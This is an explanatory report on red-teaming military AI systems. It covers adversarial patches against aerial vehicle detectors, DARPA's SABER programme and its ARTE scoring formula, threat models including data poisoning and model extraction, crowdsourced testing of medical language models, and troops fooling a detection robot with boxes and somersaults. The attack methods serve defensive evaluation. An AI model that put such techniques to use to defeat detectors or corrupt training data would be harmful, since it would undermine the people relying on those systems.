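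The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. The evidence supports this for high-altitude surveillance with several kinds of sensor, since a printed patch does not affect radar. The evidence is weaker for the hypothetical helicopter, which flies low and finds vehicles only with cameras. The study also left out decoys and attacks delivered by hacking.

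The team reasoned that even if a patch worked in 99 per cent of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the software in one will probably fool it in the next, and the helicopter might miss the vehicle for much longer.

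### What later trials found

Later physical trials have mostly confirmed that attacks weaken outside the computer, though by widely varying amounts. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches lowered object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when applied digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed on paper.

An attack on aerial vehicle detection did better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patches on and around three civilian cars and filmed them from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the limit RAND found. With a patch of about one square metre on the roof, the detector's confidence fell to between 0.20 and 0.34 of its normal level from the building, and to between 0.21 and 0.75 from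 the drone. If the invented helicopter normally gave a truck a score of 0.9 and reported anything above 0.5, a fall to 0.2 of normal would hide the truck, but at 0.75 of normal the helicopter would still report it.

The trial also suggests that relying on simulation can mislead testers. In the digital tests, strips laid around the car reduced the detector's confidence more than the roof patch did, but on the real street the roof patch worked better. Also in the digital tests, a random pattern pasted on the roof cut the detector's overall score from 56 to 20, while the optimised patch cut it to 6. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, which reduced confidence far more than random ones did, but much of the fall in the overall score seems to come from covering the roof. They describe the threat as an upper bound because they used an older detector and gave the attacker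 full knowledge of it.

Results vary more on commercial equipment. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) covers 30 combinations of attack and commercial car system. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, so no combination had the average success rate of 6.67 per cent. Some of these products were also much more vulnerable than academic models to attacks built without access to the target system, so a laboratory success rate for one model is not an upper bound for another.

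The rest of a system can also stop an attack on one component from changing what the system does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle once its tracking, planning and control software were running. But the paper also cites Sato and colleagues, who found that patches on a road surface could steer a car out of its lane before a driver had time to react. These results are a good reason to test each complete system instead of assuming that laboratory figures generally overstate an attack's effect.

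### The case for giving testers full access

Giving testers the weights can be worthwhile even if enemies rarely have them, because secrets leak and equipment gets captured. Every small helicopter that crashes behind enemy lines carries its model with it, and DARPA allows its own red team to try to extract weights from the systems it attacks.

Testers also have much less time than an enemy. Recent black-box methods can fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A computer can do that easily, but an army is unlikely to fly 1,000 sorties to test one attack. With a copy of the model, a red team can search overnight and save its flying hours for promising attacks. NIST analyses white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case and show whether a proposed defence works.

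Testing with full access skips the question of whether the enemy could have broken in. It can also produce a long list of weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the field, which engineers may then spend months fixing. DARPA tells bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that its exercises will compare several levels of access.

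Testers can avoid much of the problem by searching for attacks with full access to the model and then repeating the best ones under each opponent's real limits. If a pattern found with the weights fails on a printed board at 60 metres, they can give it a low priority. If a skilled team with the weights finds nothing, that is also fairly strong evidence of robustness, whereas a team without them that finds nothing in a week may only have run out of time.

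### Threats that intelligence agencies have validated

In conventional testing, the choice of enemy usually starts with intelligence. When an army is buying an armoured vehicle, analysts use captured examples, imagery and intercepted signals to estimate which missiles the vehicle will meet in service. Intelligence officials validate the estimate against the evidence. Testers then obtain the missiles, or build substitutes and show that they behave enough like the originals. This process keeps programme managers from picking an easy enemy and testers from failing a vehicle against a weapon nobody owns.

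The method suits missiles, which take years to develop and leave evidence during that time. Parking a truck beside a barn takes no development, so analysts can't report the trick until somebody has used it. They are less likely to hear of it when it works, because nobody files a report on a truck that the helicopter missed. By the time analysts have described the trick, officials have validated it and testers have booked a range, the drivers may have switched to another, as drone and jammer crews in Ukraine have repeatedly done. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice that the enemy had defeated its equipment and to replace it.

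For a new kind of countermeasure, testers have to imagine possible threats as well as collect known ones. The National Academies recommend that the US Air Force simulate novel attacks inferred from current research, even where nobody knows their exact effects. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers publish most such attacks openly, so a military can follow the literature and reproduce them. Reproducing them is important because the RAND team could not replicate some published attacks and suspected that their inventors had picked the best examples.

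A programme manager can dismiss a postulated threat as imaginary, and the best way to answer that objection is to demonstrate the attack. If soldiers defeat the helicopter with materials the enemy is known to have, the army doesn't need an intelligence report to know that the enemy could do it too. Testers should still report these results separately from those against validated threats, so that officials know which attacks the enemy has used and which it could use.

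### Three opponents for the hypothetical helicopter

The table applies the threat model to three invented enemies of the invented helicopter.

| | Improvising infantry unit | Electronic warfare unit | State laboratory with a captured drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get its trucks through unseen | Make reports late, missing or wrong over a whole area | Find a weakness that works against every helicopter of this type |
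| Knowledge | When helicopters fly, and which trucks get attacked afterwards | Radio frequencies and signal types; little about the model | Sensors, architecture and the weights of one version |
| Access | The scene in front of the camera | The scene, the sensors and the radio links | All of these, plus a working copy; perhaps the data store, by hacking |
| Budget and time | Nets, mud, plywood; days | Jammers and trained crews; hours to weeks | Computers, engineers and workshops; months |
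| What it can do | Hide trucks, park in odd places, build decoys | Jam video, falsify navigation signals, dazzle cameras | Design patches, extract the model, poison retraining data |
| Tests that follow | Free play in which soldiers learn what the helicopter saw and try again | Flights against a jamming crew that chooses its own moments; checks on whether operators notice wrong locations | Full-access search, then flights against the best printed patterns; attempts to slip false examples into a trial retraining run |

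The army should probably test against the infantry unit first, because nearly every enemy can use its methods and the tests need few specialists. RAND's results with static and Woo and Lee's results with random patterns both suggest that crude methods can do much of the damage. If the helicopter can't cope with nets and barns, the army has little reason to pay for the laboratory test yet.

RAND's experiment suggests that the manufacturer's three-monthly updates would offer limited protection after a drone is captured. An attacker who knew only the model's architecture, and had to train a substitute, still cut accuracy from 73 to 15 per cent, and the laboratory would start with more information than that. Flying several models in rotation may not help. When the RAND team divided its training data among three models, each was weaker than a single model trained on all the data and did worse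 under attack.

The three opponents may also work together. A laboratory may need months to design a pattern, but it can then print the pattern on boards for infantry, who can screw them onto a truck roof without knowing anything about the model. A test that limits infantry to what they could invent themselves would miss this, so at least one free-play trial should give them the best pattern the full-access search has found.

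## Running an AI red team against a battlefield system

A red team plays the enemy described in a threat model and attacks real equipment. Armed forces already have authorised hackers try to break into their computer networks, but they have much less experience of attacking the AI in a vehicle or an aircraft. In March 2025 DARPA asked companies and universities to help build a team that could test such AI, under a two-year programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme's published plans show how such a team might work.

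DARPA wrote that the armed forces had well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity but none for testing resistance to attacks on AI. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, gave a second reason for it in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He thought earlier work had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the stored training data.

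### The teams and the two exercises

SABER has three groups. Contractors develop attack tools, and one of them combines everyone's tools into a single kit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and military research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. Existing research teams, known as blue teams, supply the vehicles and drones.

The contractors and the government team together form the AI red team, so the people who judge how well an attack worked also took part in it and have some reason to see it succeed. This conflict matters less than it would in an operational test, because DARPA is developing a method, not deciding whether to buy a vehicle. An army that used the same arrangement to decide on a purchase would need someone else to judge the attacks.

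The programme has two exercises, each built round one kind of machine.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ground vehicle that drives itself across country to a goal | Small helicopter-type drone that flies itself on reconnaissance or strike missions |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal camera, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Cameras and perhaps a thermal camera |
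| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of missions the drone completes |
| Where the red team can expect the machine | On fairly predictable paths | From any direction |
| Planned location | West Coast of the United States | East Coast |

Each exercise lasts nine months, with a trial of about a week in months one, three, six and nine. In the first trial the red team uses only existing tools and tactics, which gives a baseline. The later trials use whatever the contractors have built by then. There are four months of preparation before the first exercise and two months for writing up the methods after the second.

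DARPA wants to find out whether a red team with the latest tools assesses a system better than a team without them. The schedule can't fully isolate the effect of the tools, because by month nine the team will also have spent eight months learning about the same vehicle, and some of any improvement will come from that familiarity. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the two effects, but the published plan does not include one.

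DARPA chose the two machines because they differ in viewpoint, lighting and freedom of movement, and it argues that tactics that work on both should apply to new battlefield systems. Two machines are a small sample to generalise from, particularly as both depend on similar kinds of camera and use models that classify or detect things. DARPA told bidders that language models were outside the programme.

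### What the red team may know and do

Under the solicitation, the red team starts with no access to the machines. It receives no passwords, no model weights and no pre-planted backdoor on the sensors. If an attack needs the weights, the team has to obtain them. The purpose is to make the test include gaining access, which laboratory studies of attacks usually leave out.

DARPA relaxed the rule in its answers to bidders. The red team will get general information about each machine, because it needs this to prepare, and will get more in some trials. The team can learn from one trial to the next but will have no back-and-forth with the blue team. In these respects it resembles an enemy who has read public descriptions of the machines and observed a few missions.

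DARPA lets the red team use many means of attack, including printed patterns, hacking, radio interference and mathematically designed inputs, but the attack must affect an AI component. For example, the red team may break into a vehicle's network and alter the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. It also may not attack the blue team's command posts.

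The rule keeps the programme focused on AI, since other teams already test ordinary hacking and jamming. But an enemy would use whichever attack was easiest. Against the hypothetical reconnaissance helicopter, that might be jamming the radio link that carries reports to the operator, which the rule excludes because the AI would still be working normally. A vehicle that did well in a SABER exercise would have shown some resistance to attacks on its AI, but the army would need other tests to learn how it coped with jamming.

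The red team may also attack indirectly, with an input that the AI interprets correctly but that makes the rest of the system fail, so long as this has the intended effect on the mission. The red team will share its findings with the blue teams, but the SABER programme does not aim to make their machines more robust.

### Contracts and progress

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the first contracts date from 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), a summary of federal contract records, lists 51 bids and a value of up to $3.9 million over two years for the contract with BAE Systems, a defence company. DARPA awarded Lockheed Martin $4.7 million the same day. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), the magazine's editor wrote that more awards might follow. In May,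 Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner on autonomy.

These three contracts total about $12.6 million, excluding the costs of the government team and the machines. That is a modest sum for a programme that has to cover printed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare against two different machines.

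If the 24-month schedule began with the February contracts, the baseline trial fell in about June 2026 and the first trial with new tools in about August. The ground exercise would end in about February 2027 and the drone exercise in about November. DARPA does not seem to have published any results by early October 2026, and it may never publish many. Trial participants need at least a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. For now, SABER is evidence of how a military might organise AI red-teaming, but not of how easily an enemy could defeat these machines.

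DARPA expects to pass its methods to other offices, including the Pentagon test office, US Cyber Command and the army office that buys training and simulation equipment. It eventually wants a software agent that can study a system's description and recommend which attacks the red team should try.

### How to read the programme's score

DARPA measures progress with a formula called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

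```
ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)
```

P is the share of the machine's performance that remains under attack. If the ground vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 16 under attack, P is 0.8. T is the time the red team takes to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is what the attack costs, each expressed as a fraction of a maximum. The three θ (theta) weights set how much each quantity counts and add up to 1. An attacker wants P, T and C to be small, so the formula takes the reciprocal to give a more effective red team a higher score.

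The red team should raise its ARTE score above the baseline by 10 per cent in month three, 20 per cent in month six and 40 per cent in month nine. If the weights are equal and the baseline attack has a P of 0.8, a T of 0.6 and a C of 0.4, the weighted average is 0.6 and ARTE is 1.67, so the 40 per cent target is about 2.33. The red team could reach it without doing more damage by reducing the sum of T and C from 1.0 to about 0.49. If time and cost stayed the same, P would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.29.

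The table compares these two routes with two extreme cases, again with equal weights.

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | |
| Same damage, in about half the time and at half the cost | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 2.34 | +41% |
| Much more damage, at the same time and cost | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.34 | +41% |
| No damage, but very quick and cheap | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.50 | +50% |
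| Machine stopped completely, at the maximum time and cost | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −10% |

The second and third attacks have the same score, but they would mean different things to an officer deciding whether to send the vehicle out. The second leaves the vehicle moving at 16 kilometres an hour, but more enemy units could afford that attack. The third slows the vehicle to about 6 kilometres an hour. The quick, useless attack scores higher than both. DARPA defines an attack effect as something that degrades the system, so in practice nobody should enter a useless attack, but the formula doesn't rule it out. The worst case for an army, a slow and expensive attack that stops every vehicle, scores less than the baseline.

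Choosing the weights well would fix part of this. If P had a weight above about 0.61 and the rest were split evenly between time and cost, saving time and money could not by itself meet the 40 per cent target from this starting point, so the red team would have to do more damage. DARPA had not published the weights when it asked for bids, and it says they may differ between the ground vehicle and the drone.

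The score also depends on the maximum values for time and cost, and DARPA plans to decide how to set them after each baseline trial. If officials doubled both maximums, T would fall to 0.3 and C to 0.2, and the same attack would score 2.31, an apparent gain of 38 per cent. So the maximums have to stay fixed within an exercise, and a score from the ground vehicle can't be compared directly with one from the drone.

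Counting time and cost makes sense because ordinary infantry might use a cheap attack. But the cost per vehicle depends on how testers account for design work. An attack that took a laboratory months to design looks expensive if testers assign all that work to the first vehicle, and nearly free if they spread it over a thousand.

A rising score also shows that the red team has improved, not that the vehicle has gotten worse. To compare two vehicles, testers would need the same red team with the same tools, weights and maximums. DARPA calls the inverse of ARTE a proxy for operational security risk, but a low value means high risk, because the inverse gets smaller as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging.

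One of DARPA's slides for bidders could cause more confusion. For the drone, it divides the failure rate under attack by the mission success rate without an attack. Taken literally, P would rise as the attack did more harm. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem by dividing performance under attack by performance without an attack.

DARPA says the metric is meant to bring out a range of workable attacks rather than a single best one, and its slides plot P, T and C on separate axes. Anyone who receives an ARTE score should ask for those three numbers, the weights and the maximums.

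### An engagement from rules to second attempt

Suppose the army asks a red team to test the invented helicopter. Before anyone touches the equipment, the red team agrees on rules of engagement with the host, the army unit or office that owns it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the Department of Defense, describes what such rules cover in cybersecurity. They specify the scope, the threat model, the legal position, and who will receive the report and when. They also set limits to prevent accidental losses.

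For the helicopter, the rules would specify the range, the radio frequencies the team may disturb and the height below which nobody may dazzle a pilot's camera. They would also require the team to test any false training images on a copy of the retraining system, because otherwise the next quarterly update could spread the sabotage to units in the field. SABER's exercises include a working copy of a retraining pipeline for this kind of trial, though DARPA does not promise that the blue team will retrain on the corrupted data.

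The red team's rules determine much of the result. If they forbid the team to touch the data store, the team can't test for data poisoning, and a reader who skips the first page of the report may take the lack of findings as good news.

The red team then does reconnaissance. It reads public documents, watches flights if the threat model allows it, and works out which sensors the helicopter carries and how the helicopter gets its software. DARPA identifies eight places where an attacker might interfere with a system like this, from the scene in front of the camera to the data store and the computer that runs the model. The team looks for the easiest one to attack and may practise on a substitute system. DARPA told its contractors that the government might provide one but that they should be ready to use their own.

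The team should record the hours and money it spends from this point on, including compute. If it makes no progress in two weeks, the army will want to know whether a more patient enemy would have done better, and it can't judge that without a log.

The team tries its attack on the range, where the helicopter flies against vehicles that use the countermeasure and, for comparison, against the same vehicles without it. Testers alternate the two kinds of flight through the day so that they don't mistake a change in the light for the effect of the attack. The team also needs to cope with every sensor that could reveal a vehicle, as DARPA warned its bidders. A pattern that hides a truck from the daylight camera does little if the thermal camera still detects the engine.

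Testers then have to determine the attack's effect on the mission, which often differs from its effect on the model. Suppose there are 20 trucks in each condition. Without the attack, the unit reports 18 of them. With it, the software finds only 8, but the operator notices 4 more on the video, so the unit reports 12. The software's count is less than half of the original 18, but the unit's count is two-thirds of it, so P is 0.67. An operational test needs the unit's result, though engineers can use the software's result to decide where to look for problems. SABER will likewise count decisions by a person who supervises the machine.

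Operators can also make an attack more damaging. If it produces a stream of false reports, the operator may stop checking reports, and the unit could miss trucks that the software had found. The red team should record when the operator noticed something odd, because the unit can switch to another method if the operator spots an attack at once, while an unnoticed attack may keep working for weeks. DARPA plans to experiment with how hard its attacks are to detect.

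The report should record the software version, the conditions, the knowledge and access the team had, and both the failed and successful attempts, so that someone else can repeat the attack. Sinha and colleagues say the red team should at this stage demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is. The host should work with the team on a remedy. Both sides will do this badly if the programme manager treats every finding as a threat to the budget.

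The report also has to reach other people who use the same model. Sinha and colleagues describe a civilian case in which researchers extracted training data from an OpenAI model. OpenAI fixed the flaw after they reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. In an army, three contractors might build vehicle detectors for three different drones from the same starting model. A flaw found in one would help an enemy against all three, so reporting it only within one programme would leave the other two exposed.

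The helicopter's owners can then retrain the model on pictures of the trick, add a second kind of sensor, tell pilots to look again from another angle, or accept the weakness and warn units about it. Retraining is usually the quickest option to order but, as with the barns, it may stop only the trick the red team has already used.

The red team then needs a second attempt, and the rules should reserve time and money for it from the start. The team first repeats the original attack to check that the repair works at all. Suppose the unit now reports 17 of the 20 trucks, close to the 18 it found with no attack. The team then studies the repair and changes its method. If the unit finds only 13 trucks under the new attack, that is one more than the 12 it reported in the first round, before the repair. An army that stopped after the first check would have overestimated how well the repair works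 against an opponent who adapts.

SABER covers most of this sequence but not the end. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes repeated trials rather than one-off checks, and the blue teams may change their machines after hearing what the red team found. But repair is outside the programme's goals, so nobody has to test whether a particular defence survives a red team that knows about it.

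### What cyber red teams already know

Much of this procedure comes from cybersecurity, where red teams have worked for decades. The US military divides cyber testing into six phases. Testers first establish the security requirements and list the places an attacker could reach. They then search for weaknesses with the developers' help and run adversarial tests while the design can still change. Once the system is close to fielding, they do another cooperative search, and then a team playing the enemy carries out a full attack. In 2025 DARPA compared these phases with their AI equivalents and found that the first two existed only as concepts, the third as isolated efforts, and the last three not at all.

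Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is best understood as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and that the two fields should merge. They cite an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team that had exploited an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none described planning an engagement, scanning the target for openings or breaking in through ordinary software.

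These figures cover only published research, and military cyber teams publish very little. A team at a weapons range may well have attacked an AI component without writing a paper about it. Still, the pattern fits the complaint from SABER's manager that people concentrate on the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) found a similar focus in civilian practice, where testers mostly look for flaws in the model and neglect the systems and people around it.

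The strongest reason to combine the two is that an attacker can exploit a weakness no matter which specialist is responsible for it. Sinha and colleagues add that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its parts is secure, because the parts may interact badly. Engineers can also build a secure system out of insecure components if they put the right controls around them. For the invented helicopter, the controls might be a rule that no single camera frame can trigger a report, or a check that a truck's reported position is on ground a truck could reach. A team that tests only the model will not find out whether such controls work.

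Some researchers disagree, arguing that AI fails in ways that ordinary software does not, and that forcing it into cybersecurity's procedures during a period of rapid change would impose the wrong structure. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. The paper replies that an enemy still reaches the flaws through the same system, whoever catalogues them. That seems right for a drone or a vehicle, where every route of attack affects the same mission, but less obviously so for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice with no attacker involved.

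AI red teaming differs from cyber red teaming most in how easily the weaknesses it finds can be fixed. When a cyber red team finds a mistake in ordinary software, a programmer can often correct it with a few lines of code and confirm the fix with a new test. Many AI weaknesses can't be fixed this way. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade, but Sinha and colleagues judge that this work has made little progress on robustness.

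Cybersecurity has a few flaws of this sort. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in the design of modern processors that engineers generally think cannot be fully patched. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's large networks is also insecure, but too many networks depend on it for anyone to replace it. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder and add defences around the weak part.

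Sinha and colleagues suggest that red teams record each general AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate entry under it, as cybersecurity catalogues already do. For the helicopter, the class would be "the detector misses vehicles whose outline is broken up", and netting, barns and a painted board would be entries. The army could then close an entry when a repair stops that trick and still leave the class open. With a simple list of fixed bugs, the helicopter would look safer after every update, even if soldiers found a new trick each time.

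While a flaw remains unfixed, the army also has to decide whether to use the helicopter despite it and under what limits, for example only where a second sensor can confirm that an area is clear. The officer who decides is often not the engineer who received the report, so the report has to explain how the flaw affects the mission in terms the officer can use.

Civilian security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw, wait for an agreed period and then publish, and the prospect of publication gives the manufacturer a reason to act. Sinha and colleagues recommend that hosts of AI red teams permit this, and add that flaws nobody can patch may need longer waiting periods. An army can't create that pressure by publishing a way to hide from its own drones, so it needs an official outside the programme who sees the red team's report and can ask what happened to each finding.

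AI red teams also lack the shared, maintained software that handles routine work for cyber red teams and leaves them time for harder problems. Most AI attack tools are unmaintained research code, and most target only the model. SABER's combined toolkit should help if DARPA shares it widely with other testers, but it will be a collection of ways to defeat American equipment, so many people who could use it probably won't be allowed to have it.

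### Asking a crowd to test language models

Unlike vehicle detectors, language models work through ordinary conversation, so anyone who can type can test them. Developers have therefore invited large numbers of people to try. Majumdar and colleagues describe a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, as the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a smaller version for military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts tested three well-known language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases.

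The choice of participants was a strength of the exercise. A doctor is much more likely than a hacker to notice that a summary has dropped a patient's allergy, and an automated search can only look for errors that someone has told it how to recognise. The 200 participants, asking questions in their own words, also produced far more variety than a small team could have.

The figure of 800 is harder to interpret. It counts possible problems, and two people may have reported the same one. It also depends on how many people took part and how long they spent, so another model with 400 findings could be twice as good or have had half as many testers. Calculating an error rate requires the number of attempts as well as failures, and the contest that Nasr and colleagues studied had a record of both.

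A crowd of clinicians also mostly tests how a model behaves with well-meaning users. That is useful for a hospital chatbot, where most of the danger comes from honest mistakes, but it is little help in predicting how the model will handle an enemy who uses prompt injection or tampers with the records it reads. Majumdar and colleagues make a related objection, that AI red-teaming in general concentrates on the model and leaves out the software, staff and procedures that determine whether a wrong answer does any harm. In a hospital, a nurse might catch the missing allergy, or the summary might go into the patient's file unchecked.

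Crowds also usually get involved late, since an event lasting a few days tests one version of an existing model. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start at the planning stage, by asking whether a task needs AI at all, and to continue until the system goes out of service. They also warn that red-teaming is only for show if nobody tracks the findings, fixes what matters and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. For the medical exercise, that would mean deciding which of the 800 reports were real and running the same questions again on the next version of each model.

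Crowdsourced red-teaming transfers poorly to equipment in the field. A bidder asked DARPA whether SABER could use a crowd of red-teamers and send only a cleared group to the range. DARPA answered that the work would take place on site, which made a distributed team difficult. A thousand volunteers can't each drive a truck past a drone, and an army would not want to show them the drone's weaknesses. It could instead use its own soldiers, who already have clearances and know how to hide a vehicle.

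## Human opponents in field exercises and wargames

Several armies keep opposing forces whose regular job is to play the enemy. These forces try to beat the unit using a new system, often with methods that the threat model does not include.

### Units that play the enemy full time

The US Army's best-known opposing force is the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, nicknamed Blackhorse, at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. Visiting brigades fight Blackhorse there for days. Both sides fire blanks and harmless lasers, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits. Officers who belong to neither side follow the fighting, settle disputed results and lead a review afterwards.

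Blackhorse fights one visiting brigade after another on the same ground. Its soldiers know which valleys hide a convoy and where radios stop working, and they can reuse a trick that worked the month before. A brigade that brings a new drone therefore faces soldiers who have already practised against other drones.

The US Air Force's aggressor squadrons fly fighters using the tactics of likely enemies. Space aggressor squadrons imitate attacks on satellites and their signals, for example by jamming satellite navigation. China's army reverses the American colours, calling its own side red and its opposing forces "blue forces". The most famous blue force trains at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia and imitates Western methods. In a 2014 series of exercises there, it beat six of the seven brigades it fought.

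An opposing force can also reveal effects that a fixed test would probably miss. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division held an exercise called Ivy Mass before its larger one at Fort Irwin in July 2026. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the opposing force did very well by weakening the division's communications instead of jamming them completely. Soldiers may keep waiting for a slow link, although they would know they needed another one if it failed entirely. A test schedule that switches a jammer on and off would not show this.

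According to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*, the team that imitated enemy jamming at Ivy Mass also recorded how soldiers tried to get around it. The team pointed out that destroying the nearest jammer doesn't end the problem, because a real enemy would have others farther away.

Opposing forces have weaknesses as test opponents. They know their range better than most enemies would, and they may learn to exploit its scoring equipment as well as the visiting units' mistakes. They also often use their own army's vehicles. At Fort Irwin in July, the "enemy" drove Strykers, which are American. This does little harm to training, but it matters a lot when testing software like the hypothetical helicopter's. A detector's results against Strykers may not show how well it finds the Russian and Chinese vehicles it was trained on, so the exercise could make it look better or worse than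 it is.

### Ukrainian drone crews as the enemy

Armies can borrow opponents with recent combat experience. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 US soldiers, mostly from an armoured brigade based in Texas, took part in Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone regiment, helped the standing opposing force there. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians had put the entire brigade out of action, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In Germany, vehicles from Kyiv ‘take out’ a US armoured brigade*.

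In *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, Watson (2026), one of the American company commanders, disputes the newspaper's description of a "drubbing". He writes that his brigade lacked the counter-drone equipment it would have wanted. Ukrainian drones were already overhead when his column drove through the only gate into the training area, which measures 14 by 27 kilometres. The single gate was a feature of the range, though a real enemy might also watch a chokepoint.

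The scoring also favoured the drones. Observers counted a hit when a drone simply hovered over a vehicle or approached it, according to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*. In combat, some drones lose their link, miss or fail to explode, so the number of "destroyed" vehicles is probably too high, though nobody has published an estimate of the error.

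The organisers put "destroyed" equipment back into use so that the exercise could continue. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare 'so quickly'* (2026) reports that the Americans got better at camouflage, spreading out and electronic warfare over two weeks. That improvement is useful evidence because it came from facing the same opponents day after day.

Smaller Ukrainian teams have had similar effects elsewhere. In Sweden in May 2026, 17 Ukrainians played the enemy so effectively that the Swedes had to restart part of the exercise three times, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operators completely wrecked NATO drill scenario, Politico reports* (2026). In an earlier exercise in Estonia, a small team simulated the destruction of 17 armoured vehicles in half a day. RBC-Ukraine reported that this team used Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system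 that includes AI-based analysis, so the exercise tested how ordinary units coped with an enemy who had AI.

### Eight Marines and a robot

The best-known story of troops outwitting a military AI appears in the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who heard it from Phil Root, a senior official at DARPA. The agency was developing a robot that could detect people approaching a squad in a town. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data.

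On the seventh day, according to Business Insider, the Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and played a game in which anyone who could touch it without being detected would win. Eight Marines tried, and the robot detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked behind the branches of a fir tree. These Marines did not look like the walking people in the training data.

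The story is limited as evidence because it describes one game with one robot, and Scharre heard it secondhand. It omits how well the robot detected people who walked normally that day and how often it raised false alarms. The Marines had watched six days of training, so they had a better idea than most enemies would of what the software had been trained on. A soldier beside the robot would have heard the giggling, so the game tested the detector, not a squad equipped with one.

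Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023, and the field has advanced a good deal since. Newer software might detect a somersaulting Marine, or a box that moves. But the test method is still useful. Eight people with no special equipment and no list of approved attacks found several ways past the robot in a day, and most programmes could afford to repeat that.

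### How to design free play

Testers first have to decide how much freedom the enemy should have. Like a fixed test, a script suits a comparison between two versions of the helicopter's software. If testers want to know whether drivers can defeat the software, the drivers need to make their own decisions. A trial can do both by scripting a few trucks and letting the other drivers decide what to do.

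Testers need to control what the enemy knows as carefully as what equipment it has. Umpires can limit drivers to what they would learn in war by announcing "hits" a few hours after each flight, based on what the helicopter's unit reported. In a short trial, testers might reasonably tell the enemy more, because a few days of practice have to stand in for months of war. They should then record what they disclosed, so that a commander reading the result knows how much help the drivers had.

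A trial with only one round shows only the enemy's first guess. The language-model attackers that Nasr and colleagues studied succeeded by revising what had worked, and drivers need time between flights to do the same by talking and moving their nets. The helicopter's unit also needs a chance to adapt. An army in the field would change its flying hours or search patterns once it noticed that trucks were disappearing, and a trial that forbids this gives the enemy an unrealistic advantage.

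Careful records allow testers to explain the result. Each truck should carry a location recorder that is independent of the helicopter, so that testers can count the trucks that were missed. Testers should also record the raw video, the operator's actions, radio link strength, and air and equipment temperatures. If a truck goes unreported, these records show whether the software missed it, the operator dismissed it or the link dropped. The enemy commander can keep a diary of what the drivers tried and why.

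Safety rules always restrict free play. Drivers can't race through a village at night without lights, a hot engine under a net can start a fire, and jamming satellite navigation can affect civilian aircraft far beyond the range. Umpires have to enforce such limits, but they should record every proposal from the enemy commander that they refuse, so that readers of the final report can see what a real enemy could have done that the test enemy could not.

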